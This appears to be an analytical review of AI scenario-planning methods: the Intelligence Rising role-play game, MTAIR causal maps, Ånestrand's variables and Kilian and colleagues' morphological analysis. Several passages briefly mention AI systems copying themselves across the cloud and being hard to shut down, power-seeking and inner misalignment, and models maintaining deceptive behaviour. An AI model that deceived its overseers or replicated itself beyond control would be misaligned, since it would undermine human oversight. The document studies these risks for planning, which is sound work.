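| Open or secret research | Openness (development) | Players |
| Choice of products and capabilities | Domains of application (deployment) | Players, from the designers' cards |
| Laws, taxes and nationalisation | Domestic law (no heading in 2019) | Players propose, facilitator decides |
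| World chaos, later global stability | Society, economy, environment, security (landscape) | Designers chose the measure, events move it |
| Conditions for winning (online version) | Incentives (development) | Designers |
| Safety of the final system (online version) | Safety (development) | Usually dice, after the players' safety work |

The designers fixed two of the most influential factors, the speed of progress and the incentives. The time until AGI, the only factor in Korinek's 2023 scenarios, is always short in the game. Avin and colleagues admitted in 2020 that nothing guaranteed such fast progress. They chose it partly because nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, and they pointed out the bias to players after every game. By 2024 the designers thought their timeline had been surprisingly accurate.

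### Forty-three games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. All used the online version's rules, though some were played in person. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of these games, then led the three facilitators through a structured review. Each wrote down lessons separately, and together they sorted the results into groups, twelve of which covered recurring events.

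Most games began with familiar worries such as privacy, disinformation and bias. Companies recruited researchers and governments spied. When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. The Chinese government and its technology company usually behaved as one team, often planning at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they wanted favours in return and deceived it more often.

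By the middle of a game, governments were usually reacting to earlier problems. Some still focused on misinformation when companies were already trying to automate many jobs. Global stability typically fell from a starting score of 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories. The invasion slowed American companies but did not stop them.

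The last turns were the most dangerous. Companies that had spent the game telling governments about AI safety put off their own safety work until they were close to a transformative system. Thieves took model weights or research secrets from teams that had neglected security. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its system. Governments sometimes negotiated a treaty at this stage, but treaties to slow down or to develop the system jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

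In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team with the finished system whether it wanted to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team ever did. The facilitators also observed that a pause before any team had finished its system often led to a better ending. These findings are compatible because an early pause requires a sacrifice from every team, whereas a delay at the end would make one team give up its victory. The best endings came from early cooperation and agreements with strong verification, though even then a dice roll usually determined whether the system was safe.

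### What the games are evidence for

Much of the competition in Intelligence Rising was built into its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and the conditions for winning also reward a lead over the other teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Participants in the 2019 workshop found that global players had reasons to cooperate, and the later games may have differed as much because of their rules as because of real-world conditions.

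Other patterns were not written into the rules. Nobody told the Chinese teams to sit together, and the rules allowed a team to delay deployment. But these choices have explanations that apply only to a game. A player who waits on the last turn gives up a win after four hours of effort, and nobody dies if the system is unsafe. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so the close partnership between Beijing and Tencent and the finding that China was the more careful and predictable government mainly show how Western players imagine China. The facilitators saw that confident role-play was not necessarily accurate, and that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

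Role-play has a better record in some other fields. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and non-experts alike did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that took the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions. This supports using role-play to study negotiations, but nobody can yet check a game about transformative AI in the same way, because the events it portrays have not happened.

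The records are also thin. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper describes most patterns with words such as "often" and "common" instead of counts. The facilitators' three accounts are not independent, because they designed the game, wrote the paper and exchanged lessons along the way. They acknowledge these limits and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Players were mostly young, educated and well-off, and five of the games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

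A stronger test would change one rule and keep the others. Half the groups could play under the existing winning conditions and half under conditions that also reward shared success. If the second set of groups raced much less, the rules would explain most of the racing. Wargame researchers call exercises that compare decisions under different conditions "alternative conditions" games. The 43 games were not of this kind. They were mainly for teaching, and their core rules hardly changed.

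### Interactions that a list leaves out

The games are more useful as a source of ideas about how factors affect one another. For example, the risk of a bad ending grows with the number of teams that complete a transformative system on the last turn, even if no team becomes more careless. Each of these teams rolls separately for safety, and a single failure spoils the ending for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe (a figure invented for illustration) and the rolls are independent, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two and about 51% with three.

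A rival can also steal a model from a laboratory with weak security, which increases the number of teams able to deploy one and lowers the chance that all of them will do so safely. Avin's scheme lists security and safety as development factors but puts the number of actors under landscape, so a planner who examines each heading separately could miss the connection. This link does not depend on how well someone played a role such as Chinese minister, and a planner can check it outside the game by asking how many organisations could run a stolen model and how well they would test it.

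Some interactions between factors can reverse the conclusion one would draw from a single factor, such as that more safety work always improves the outcome. The facilitators often saw careful safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict, fearing that the winner would impose its values permanently. They came to think that the leading states would need to guarantee one another's autonomy as well as make their systems safe. A laboratory may also keep its safety research secret because publishing it would reveal how its models work, which leaves its rivals to deploy less safe ones.

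American elections show how a domestic event can affect international relations. In the online version, an election takes place every two turns, and dice and current events decide the result. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, earlier agreements with other countries tended to collapse. This is weak evidence about what any real president would do, because players found it difficult to switch parties. But it gives planners a reason to ask whether a treaty on AI would survive a change of government, a question that Avin's headings do not prompt.

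The game's designers chose powerful actors, so it shows little of how AI looks to people without power. Early free-form sessions suggested that actors who could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it rarely changed the outcome, though a facilitator's expectations may have contributed to that. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede, small companies led much of the real innovation. They also say the game poorly handles firms that release open models.

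### Later versions and use

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The 43 games exclude those that used it. In the 43, players in government roles tended to have trouble thinking of effective regulation, and the tree's ready-made policies may change that.

By March 2025 the teams could represent newer companies such as OpenAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher told Axios that a full game took four to five hours and that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. He wanted to run it for members of the Trump administration to persuade them that some coordination on AI development was a matter of national security. He also said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that one was under way.

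A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game. Its income was £306,497 in the year to April 2025, compared with £231,685 in its first 17 months, according to OpenCharities, which republishes official records. CSER lists leading AI laboratories and successive groups of AI doctoral students among the game's users. The charity also has a narrower role-play, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in scientific research. *Decision-Making at the Edge*, an SXSW London listing online in May 2026, announces a session on it with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had recommended more specialised games of this kind because Intelligence Rising is too broad to examine any one risk closely.

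## Causal maps: factors that act on one another

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed links between factors when players happened to trigger them. Other researchers have tried to map such links in advance, drawing an arrow wherever one factor affects another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasting, sketched a much smaller model in 2025 as groundwork for writing scenarios.

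### From a race to a catastrophe

The MTAIR team extended a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn in 2019. Convergence Analysis counts 26 factors in the new version, each with its own sub-factors. The arrows lead towards two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI project or coalition becomes too powerful for anyone to oppose and uses its power disastrously. In the other, people lose control to many AI systems at once. Both depend on "high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI that means machines that can do almost all the information-processing work in the economy, or quickly learn to do it.

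One branch begins with a race between developers, which Avin would have placed in the landscape. A race increases the budget of the leading projects. If companies race, the team assumes that the budget will grow to a share of the world economy similar to technology firms' research spending. If a government runs a large project, the budget reaches about 1% of the richest country's GDP, as in the Apollo programme. The next step is a division:

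computing power available = budget ÷ price of computing power

The price has its own sub-factors, such as how long chips will keep improving at their past rate and what will happen afterwards.

The team then compares the computing power available with the amount the machines would need. One of its five estimates starts from the human brain. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by the computing each does in a year and by 18 years of growing up, then adds a factor for the head start evolution gives a newborn. Better algorithms reduce the requirement over time. If developers use methods like today's, the machines arrive once there is enough hardware and suitable training data, so a larger budget can bring the date forward. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year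 between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase in budget is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth.

The earlier the machines arrive, the less time there is for safety research. On the map, a misaligned system requires that the machines arrive, that developers have not managed to align them beforehand, and that nobody can correct them afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machines have a 90% chance of arriving, a 40% chance of being misaligned if they arrive, and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct if they are misaligned. The chance of a misaligned system on the map is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%. If half of such systems give their project overwhelming power, the risk of this catastrophe is 9%. If a race shortens the time for research and so raises the 40% to 60%, the risk rises to 13.5%.

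The race also raises the risk by a second route. Competitors keep more of their discoveries secret, so laggards find it harder to catch up and one project is more likely to end far ahead. If this raises the chance of overwhelming power from 50% to 70%, the risk reaches about 19%. A planner who followed only the first route would miss more than half of the increase.

An arrow on the map means that information about one factor changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, an early arrival date would suggest that few scientific breakthroughs are still needed, so an arrow runs from the date to the number of breakthroughs. But if a government delayed the date by restricting chips, that would not increase the number of breakthroughs needed. Convergence Analysis considers it an advantage that planners can represent a strategy as a change to one factor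 and follow its effect on the risk. This works only along causal arrows, so planners first have to check which arrows are causal.

### The objection that the map is fragile

Convergence Analysis also calls the method "relatively fragile", because it depends on doing a lot of work correctly in advance. A simple diagram is unlikely to capture the forces that shape the risk, which are unprecedented and complex. For similar reasons, safety engineers have moved away from chains of cause and effect and towards the theory of complex systems. Kolt and colleagues explain that small changes in how the parts of such a system interact may produce very different overall effects. A power cut can cause an internet outage, which then causes more power cuts. If AI and its surroundings behave like this, leaving out one arrow could make the result wrong, even if the team estimated everything else well.

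The way a causal map combines its factors can bias its estimate. The team considered several routes to high-level machine intelligence and took the date of whichever succeeded first. The earliest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too early. But each route is complete only when the last of its requirements is met, and taking the latest of several uncertain dates tends to make the estimate too late. The team noted both biases but did not know which was larger.

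An earlier article from the project, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, addresses some of these doubts. It proposes adding "meta-uncertainties" to the model, including the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility that the team drew the map wrongly. The greater these doubts, the less confidence a user should have in the model's conclusions. But lowering confidence in the whole model cannot show which arrow is missing or whether the estimated risk is too high or too low.

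The article's better defence is that the project aimed to understand the debates, not to settle them. It concedes that the map may be more useful than its numbers. Two experts who disagree about the risk could trace the arrows back to see whether they disagree about how hard alignment is or only about when advanced AI will arrive.

To learn how experts see the subject, David Manheim, Julie Marble and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also worked on Intelligence Rising, developed a card-sorting exercise. Participants group terms from AI safety and explain their choices, and they can copy a card that fits several groups. The three had tried the exercise only within the project and had no clear way to summarise the results. A 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to reduce the work of building causal maps. If maps took less work to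 build, researchers could compare several structures, but a language model that works from published arguments would probably miss whatever those arguments omit.

### Ånestrand's eleven variables

Ånestrand divides his variables into research and development variables, which describe AI systems and the means of controlling them, and circumstantial variables, which cover the surrounding conditions. Under each variable, he lists others that it affects.

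| Variable | Ånestrand's group | Place in the 2019 scheme | One effect he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Research and development | Deployment | Military uses intensify an arms race |
| Control | Research and development | Development | Laboratories dare to automate more of their research |
| Alignment | Research and development | Development | Proof of good behaviour reassures the public |
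| Interpretability and transparency | Research and development | Development | A laboratory may withdraw a dangerous model |
| Compute | Circumstantial | Development | More of it speeds up research |
| Security | Circumstantial | Development | Weak security lets thieves take models |
| Access | Circumstantial | Deployment | Relations between states depend on who has the best models |
| Incidents | Circumstantial | No heading | A disaster may frighten the public |
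| Public opinion | Circumstantial | Landscape | Voters press for regulation |
| Regulation and government control | Circumstantial | No heading | A law may forbid open-weight releases |
| Geopolitics | Circumstantial | Landscape | Governments in a race avoid strict regulation |

Ånestrand's two groups don't match Avin's categories. Ånestrand classes compute and security as circumstantial, while Avin places both under development. This mismatch matters less than the differences between Avin and Maas, because weak security leads to theft whichever category it is in.

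One of Ånestrand's sample scenarios begins with a leak from a leading American laboratory. Development, deployment and landscape all play a part in it:

1. Outsiders get hold of a model that the laboratory failed to protect (development to deployment).
2. A criminal uses it for scams on a large scale (within deployment).
3. People discover that the scams involved a leaked AI, and they are angry (deployment to landscape).
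4. They demand regulation, and the government responds (within the landscape).
5. The new rules make the leading laboratories tighten their security (landscape to development).
6. Rival states find it harder to steal models (development to deployment).
7. The rivals' position changes (deployment to landscape).

Ånestrand does not explain how the model leaked, but weak security is the most likely cause on his list of effects. The story changes category five times in seven steps, so specialists in a single category would see only part of it.

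A chain like this can seem more likely than it is. If each of the six steps after the leak has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The public might blame the scammers and forget the laboratory. The rules might also achieve less than hoped. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation often displaces harm instead of eliminating it, and that its effects are often delayed. Better security would not recover the leaked copy, and a criminal who could not steal the next model might use an open-weight one.

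### Feedback loops

After the seventh step, rivals who can no longer steal models may put more money into building their own, and the American laboratory may then neglect security again in its hurry to stay ahead. A chain of effects that returns to the factor where it began is a *feedback loop*. The MTAIR map cannot contain one, because its arrows must never lead back to their starting point. The team acknowledged this weakness and gave the example of early AI changing economic growth, which in turn affects the budget for AI. A modeller can avoid this by drawing every factor once for each year, so that AI in 2027 affects the economy in 2028, but the map then becomes very large.

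Ånestrand's lists contain at least two loops that pass through capability. In one, a reinforcing loop, more capable AI intensifies an arms race, governments gather computing power for national projects, and that computing power makes AI more capable still. In the other, a balancing loop, more capable AI causes worse incidents, a frightened public demands regulation, and regulation slows development, which counteracts the initial rise in capability.

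The reinforcing loop can weaken the balancing one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms use the race with China as an argument against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the race in 2025, he said the way to win was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". An anonymous expert, one of 272 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also linked the race to lobbying for deregulation.

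Another comment in the same study suggests, by contrast, that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 US nuclear accident, because of the backlash that would follow. If so, the balancing loop can work before any accident happens. These comments are individual opinions, so they make both loops credible but don't show which is stronger.

A writer who leaves out feedback that counteracts a trend may settle a scenario's ending without meaning to. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds only reinforcing feedback. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to resist, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because they act on their expectations. For example, a sound bank can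 fail if enough customers believe it will. This is a good reason to include public reaction in a scenario, though Jedlička thinks the conflict itself could be among the worst disruptions.

Loops also make "which category matters most?" a poor question. In the arms-race loop, suppose that each of the three links passes on 80% of any change. A rise of one unit in capability then returns as a further 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 units, which go round the loop again. The total rise is

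1 + 0.512 + 0.512² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 2.05

The three links are the effects of capability on rivalry, of rivalry on computing power, and of computing power on capability. Because their strengths multiply, halving any one of them has the same effect, reducing the total to about 1.34. None of them can be singled out as the most important, just as neither the length nor the width of a field contributes more to its area.

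The question can be answered over a period too short for the effects to feed back to the factor that caused them. Over a longer period, planners would do better to ask which link someone can weaken, and how soon.

### Chance and ignorance

Ånestrand separates uncertainty about a scenario that comes from chance in the world (*aleatoric*) from uncertainty that comes from the writer's own ignorance (*epistemic*). His example is AI that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. He gave a 70% probability that such AI would be spreading through the cloud at some point before 2030, and thought this figure largely reflected chance.

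The consequences of self-copying AI were harder to predict. The copies might struggle to get resources and barely affect the world, or they might do trillions of dollars of damage. Ånestrand did not know how easily they could acquire resources or how hard they would be to shut down, so any probability he gave would mostly have reflected his lack of knowledge. He therefore includes self-copying AI in many scenarios, gives it very different effects, and tells readers which parts are guesses.

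Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to put numbers on the difference. Imagine a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn records the player's knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a star will come up (C = 1/6), certainty that it will not (N = 2/6), and ignorance (I = 3/6). Two measures follow from them:

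- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star, which is C, or 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star, which is 1 − N, or 4/6.

A player who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at C / (C + N), or 1/3.

The same probability can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. Lohn's example is a 25% estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This could mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. It could also mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, in which case the expert has almost no evidence either way and extinction has a Plausibility of 0.997. The MTAIR team planned to express both structural disagreements and numerical estimates as probabilities by default. It had also considered Dempster–Shafer theory, the branch of mathematics that Lohn's two measures come from.

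Lohn argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk. His argument casts doubt on how Ånestrand interpreted his own 70%. Whether AI will copy itself through the cloud by 2030 depends partly on luck, such as one engineer's carelessness. It also depends on what the systems can do and how well companies guard their computers, which researchers can investigate.

If the uncertainty comes from chance, planners need a plan that works for either result. Ånestrand imagines a small committee voting on whether to shut down a flawed AGI, with the outcome depending on who its members are and what information they receive. If the uncertainty comes from ignorance instead, research may take less effort than preparing for every possibility. In the leak scenario, for example, an experiment could test how much a stolen model adds to what scammers can already do.

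Research has made less progress on society's reactions than on the behaviour of models. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond. Ånestrand's chain also depends on society's response, since the public gets angry in the third step and the government acts in the fourth. No test of the leaked model could show whether either would happen.

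## Kilian and colleagues: fourteen factors and an expert survey

Planners who use *morphological analysis* list the possible values of every factor, form all the combinations and discard any containing two values that can't both be true of the same world. Unlike a causal map, the method doesn't show how factors influence each other. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) is the fullest academic application of the method to AI. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who all worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States, surveyed experts and used their ratings to narrow more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios.

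### Eight combinations and one contradiction

Three of their factors, reduced to two values each, show how the method works. AI may stay at about its 2022 level or reach AGI. The transition may be slow, or so fast that a system at about human level becomes superintelligent within days or even minutes. The best system may belong to one laboratory or be open to everyone. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

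The *consistency check* tests whether each pair of values from different factors can occur together. Each pair of factors gives four pairs of values, so there are 12 to check. Eleven are at least conceivable. The other, AI at its 2022 level with a fast transition, is contradictory because a fast transition ends in superintelligence by definition.

| | Capability | Transition | Who has the best system | Result |
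|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 level | Slow | One laboratory | Keep |
| 2 | 2022 level | Slow | Everyone | Keep |
| 3 | 2022 level | Fast | One laboratory | Discard |
| 4 | 2022 level | Fast | Everyone | Discard |
| 5 | AGI | Slow | One laboratory | Keep |
| 6 | AGI | Slow | Everyone | Keep |
| 7 | AGI | Fast | One laboratory | Keep |
| 8 | AGI | Fast | Everyone | Keep |

One bad pair reduces the eight combinations to six. Checking 12 pairs saves no work when there are only eight combinations to read, but the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Nine factors with four values each make 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs, according to Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015).

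Ritchey, who has run such exercises for Swedish public agencies, gives three grounds for rejecting a pair: the values contradict each other logically, as in the example; they conflict with what people know about the world; or the group finds the pair unacceptable. The third ground makes sense when the group is designing a policy, but it is risky in scenario work because it could remove the bad futures that planners most need to think about.

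A facilitator asks the group whether each pair of values fits together and records the reasons for the answer. When people cannot agree, the cause is often a vague definition, which is why Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector".

The check can miss a contradiction that involves three values. A lone programmer might build a modest system with current methods, a company might reach AGI with current methods, and a lone programmer might reach AGI with a new method that needs little computing power. Each pair of values therefore passes, but a lone programmer would need an implausible amount of computing power to reach AGI with current methods.

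Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that the check can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations. He expects it to remove less when the subject is the distant future, because few developments can be ruled out with confidence. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, nevertheless removed most combinations in a study of Earth a thousand years from now, meant to guide astronomers looking for alien technology. They rejected 8 of 20 pairs of political, economic and social values, which reduced 16 combinations to 3. For technology they rejected 50 of 113 pairs, which reduced 360 combinations to 11. A language model drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. But they kept moderately consistent pairs for values and only highly consistent ones for technology, so some of the reduction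 in technology combinations came from a stricter standard.

### The factors and their values

Kilian and colleagues class six of their factors as technological transitions, three as "socio-technical ecology" and five as control. The table divides the first class in two and adds each factor's place in Avin's 2019 scheme.

| Group | Factor | Values | Place in the 2019 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological change and diffusion | Capability and generality | About the 2022 level; moderate; "AI ecology" of many interacting systems; AGI | Deployment |
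| | Transition | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast | Development |
| | Diffusion | Open to everyone; several leading companies; one laboratory or programme | Deployment and landscape |
| Paradigm, accelerants and timeline | Paradigm | Current methods are enough; a new approach is needed; a hybrid | Development |
| | Accelerant | Compute overhang; new insight; embodiment or new data | Development |
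| | Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40; over 40 | None (largely a result) |
| Race dynamics and risk | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race | Landscape |
| | Dominant risk | Misuse; failures; structural | None (an outcome) |
| | Technical safety risk | Misaligned goals; power-seeking; inner misalignment | None (an outcome) |
| Governance and control | Safety techniques | Current ones scale up; new ones are needed; each system needs its own | Development |
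| | Developer | Coalition of states; one country; company or other institution; individual | Landscape |
| | Region | United States and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America | Landscape |
| | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong | Landscape |
| | Corporate governance | Standards decline; companies coordinate more; companies agree on standards | Landscape |

A compute overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a better algorithm can suddenly put to use. Embodiment means an AI learns through a real or simulated body. Structural risks come from the way AI changes its surroundings, for example by making people less used to deciding for themselves or making war more likely. Inner misalignment occurs when developers train a system on the right goal but it learns a different one that they cannot detect.

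Four of the factors have four values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544. Kilian and colleagues give the same total. They also say there are 47 values, but their table lists (4 × 4) + (10 × 3) = 46.

### The survey

Kilian and colleagues sought answers from universities, AI companies, machine-learning researchers, and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence. They also approached online forums about AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.

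Respondents rated the likelihood of each value on a five-step scale, from highly unlikely (0–10%) to highly likely (91–100%). To rate impact, they said how much the value would increase or decrease security if it came about. In the survey worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian told them that the exercise was "just to create a risk-likelihood continuum, not prediction".

The averages are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a higher impact means more danger. A fast transition had the highest impact (88), followed by an arms race (86) and power-seeking by AI systems (84). Agreed corporate safety standards had the lowest (12). Respondents thought it most likely that advanced AI would come from the United States or Western Europe (78). They thought it least likely that it would come from Africa or Latin America, or that AI would stay near its 2022 level (27 each).

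The likelihood figures can be used to rank values, but they are not probabilities and cannot give the chance of a scenario. The three timelines cover every date on which advanced AI could arrive, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. The ratings are 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151. This is to be expected when people rate each value separately.

### From ratings to four scenarios

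The ratings became scenarios in four main steps:

1. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of every two values they paired. AGI had an impact of 74 and a likelihood of 51, and a competitive transition had 50 and 55, so the pair scored 62 and 53.
2. They sorted the pairs into four groups with *k-means*, a standard computer method. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle.
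3. They matched each value to the group in which it scored highest.
4. They wrote a story around the values in each group.

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | About the 2022 level | Moderate | AI ecology | AGI |
| Diffusion | Open to everyone | Several companies | Several companies | One laboratory or programme |
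| Race dynamics | Isolation | Monopolisation | Monopolisation | Arms race |
| Main danger | Misuse | Structural | Misaligned goals | Failures and power-seeking |
| Region | United States or Europe | The West | The West | East or South Asia |
| Timeline | Over 40 years | 20 to 40 years | 20 to 40 years | Under 20 years |
| Authors' assessment | Low impact, moderate likelihood | Among the more plausible | Low impact, moderate likelihood | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

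In Balancing Act, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the big technology companies lose their lead. Cyberattacks are the main worry, and scattered researchers slowly work towards a new kind of AI. In Accelerating Change, a few companies grow more powerful than states, and technology moves faster than institutions can manage. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general abilities arise from many communicating systems rather than a single powerful machine, much like the "comprehensive AI services" that could win a game of Intelligence Rising. In Emergence, governments treat AI as a strategic asset and some nationalise their leading companies. Current methods keep improving until a compute overhang allows a sudden jump.

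The method's weak point is that it averages likelihood scores. A combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, yet AGI with a competitive transition scores 53 for likelihood while AGI alone scores 51. Averaging also gives an ordinary score to the contradictory pair from the toy example. AI at its 2022 level scores 27 and a fast transition scores 45, so the pair scores 36 when it should score zero.

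K-means then groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not they are likely to occur together. For example, "over 40 years" and "current safety techniques scale up" both have an impact of 34, with likelihoods of 43 and 42, so the algorithm treats them as almost identical. But there is no obvious reason for them to occur together, and today's safety techniques seem less likely to suit AI that is 40 years away.

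### What the consistency check removed

These faults would matter less if a strict check had come first. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they had removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but the 46 values in their fourteen factors make only 981 pairs of values from different factors. The extra pairs may come from three additional "superintelligence scenarios" defined in their appendix, such as the internet developing an intelligence of its own. Values with similar names appear in their network analysis. Counting the three scenarios as a fifteenth factor adds 46 × 3 = 138 pairs and brings the total to 1,119, one short of the reported figure. If that is how the number arose, they removed pairs of values from the same factor and practically nothing else.

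Their definitions contain contradictions that a group discussing each pair would probably have found. The definition of misuse as the dominant risk begins with the statement that alignment is under control, but all three values of technical safety risk describe an alignment problem that remains serious and unsolved. Misuse is therefore incompatible with every value of technical safety risk, and the Balancing Act scenario, whose main danger is misuse, cannot be consistent. In such a case, Ritchey's software requires the group to add a value such as "none of the above", which here would be "alignment solved". The study would then have 47 values and 20,155,392 combinations.

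Shadow Intelligent Networks has a similar problem. Kilian and colleagues describe it as a low-capability future, but their definition of an AI ecology includes systems that match or surpass people in several domains.

Ritchey also advises groups to write down why they rejected or accepted each pair. Kilian and colleagues give no such record. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later used factors with two possible values each and published its exclusion rules.

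### Causes, outcomes and missing factors

Of the fourteen factors, five belong to the landscape and four to development. Only capability belongs wholly to deployment. Diffusion belongs only partly to deployment, because "open to everyone" describes access while "several leading companies" describes the number of actors. The study does not vary the areas in which people use AI, the safeguards on a released system or the speed at which businesses adopt it, so it is of little use to someone deciding how to release a model.

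The economy appears only through race dynamics, whose possible values include monopolies and closed markets. No factor covers growth, wages or investment. Nor does any cover public opinion or national law, although international and corporate governance each have a factor. These factors would therefore leave out two of the main steps in Ånestrand's story of a leaked model, in which public anger leads to new regulation.

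Some of the factors result from others. Whether misuse or system failure becomes the dominant risk depends on who has AI, how well safety techniques work and how hard developers are racing. A planner who chooses the dominant risk at the start is assuming something the scenario should help to find out. The same is true of technical safety risk. Removing both factors would leave 15,116,544 ÷ 9 = 1,679,616 combinations, and planners could work out the main dangers of each scenario afterwards. The timeline is harder to classify because it results from the paradigm and the accelerant but also determines how long governments have to prepare, so there is a case for keeping it.

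Events have already ruled out one value, low capability. Kilian and colleagues posted their first version on 6 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and defined low capability as only marginal progress beyond the systems of that time. AI has since won gold medals in mathematics. A planner can therefore drop the quarter of the combinations that contain this value, along with the original form of the Balancing Act scenario. This correction is quick to make because the study lists and defines its values.

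### Whose opinions the clusters contain

The reliability of the clusters depends on the experts surveyed. Respondents assessed their own expertise, and those with basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings. More experienced respondents stayed closer to the average, which Kilian and colleagues attribute to more careful judgement. Another possible reason is that these respondents had read the same arguments. The high ratings for the danger of AI systems seeking power surprised the researchers, but may partly reflect recruitment on alignment forums, where people are more likely than most to worry about it. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that experts have a poor record of predicting AI.

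The main argument for clustering is that picking scenarios by hand may be worse, because a researcher can follow personal views and oversimplify the evidence. Tapio (2003) gave this warning in *Disaggregative policy Delphi* when proposing cluster analysis for a study of Finnish transport policy. Clusters may also expose assumptions that the experts share without noticing. If the experts all connect a fast transition with an arms race, a planner can ask whether a fast transition might instead happen inside a cooperative international project.

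Kilian and colleagues did look for such connections by linking values whose ratings were correlated, and they found two communities. One includes a fast transition, an arms race, weak international governance and a timeline under 20 years. The other includes cooperation, strong governance and a timeline over 40 years. The communities also divide almost perfectly by danger. Every value in the first that has an impact rating scored at least 53, and every one in the second scored 56 or less. The grouping could reflect a shared belief that speed and rivalry go together, but it may reflect little more than which values respondents feared and which they hoped for.

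Asking respondents about the connections directly would be a better test of shared assumptions. For example, they could rate how likely an arms race is if the transition is fast, and again if it is slow. Nobody could answer questions about all 981 pairs, but each person could answer a few dozen.

### Choosing a few scenarios from many

Even a strict check would probably leave far too many combinations to write up. If it removed 99% of them, about 151,000 would remain. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) report in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* that most writers on the subject agree that the chosen scenarios should be internally consistent and differ substantially from one another.

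The six combinations left in the toy example show how to apply the second test. A planner who is limited to two scenarios might look for a pair that differs on all three factors. Combinations 2 and 7 do, and they resemble Balancing Act and Emergence. Combinations 1 and 8 also differ on all three, but number 8 describes a fast jump to AGI that everyone can use, which none of the study's four scenarios covers. The planner still has to decide which contrast matters. For a government worried about terrorism, number 8 may be the most important of the six.

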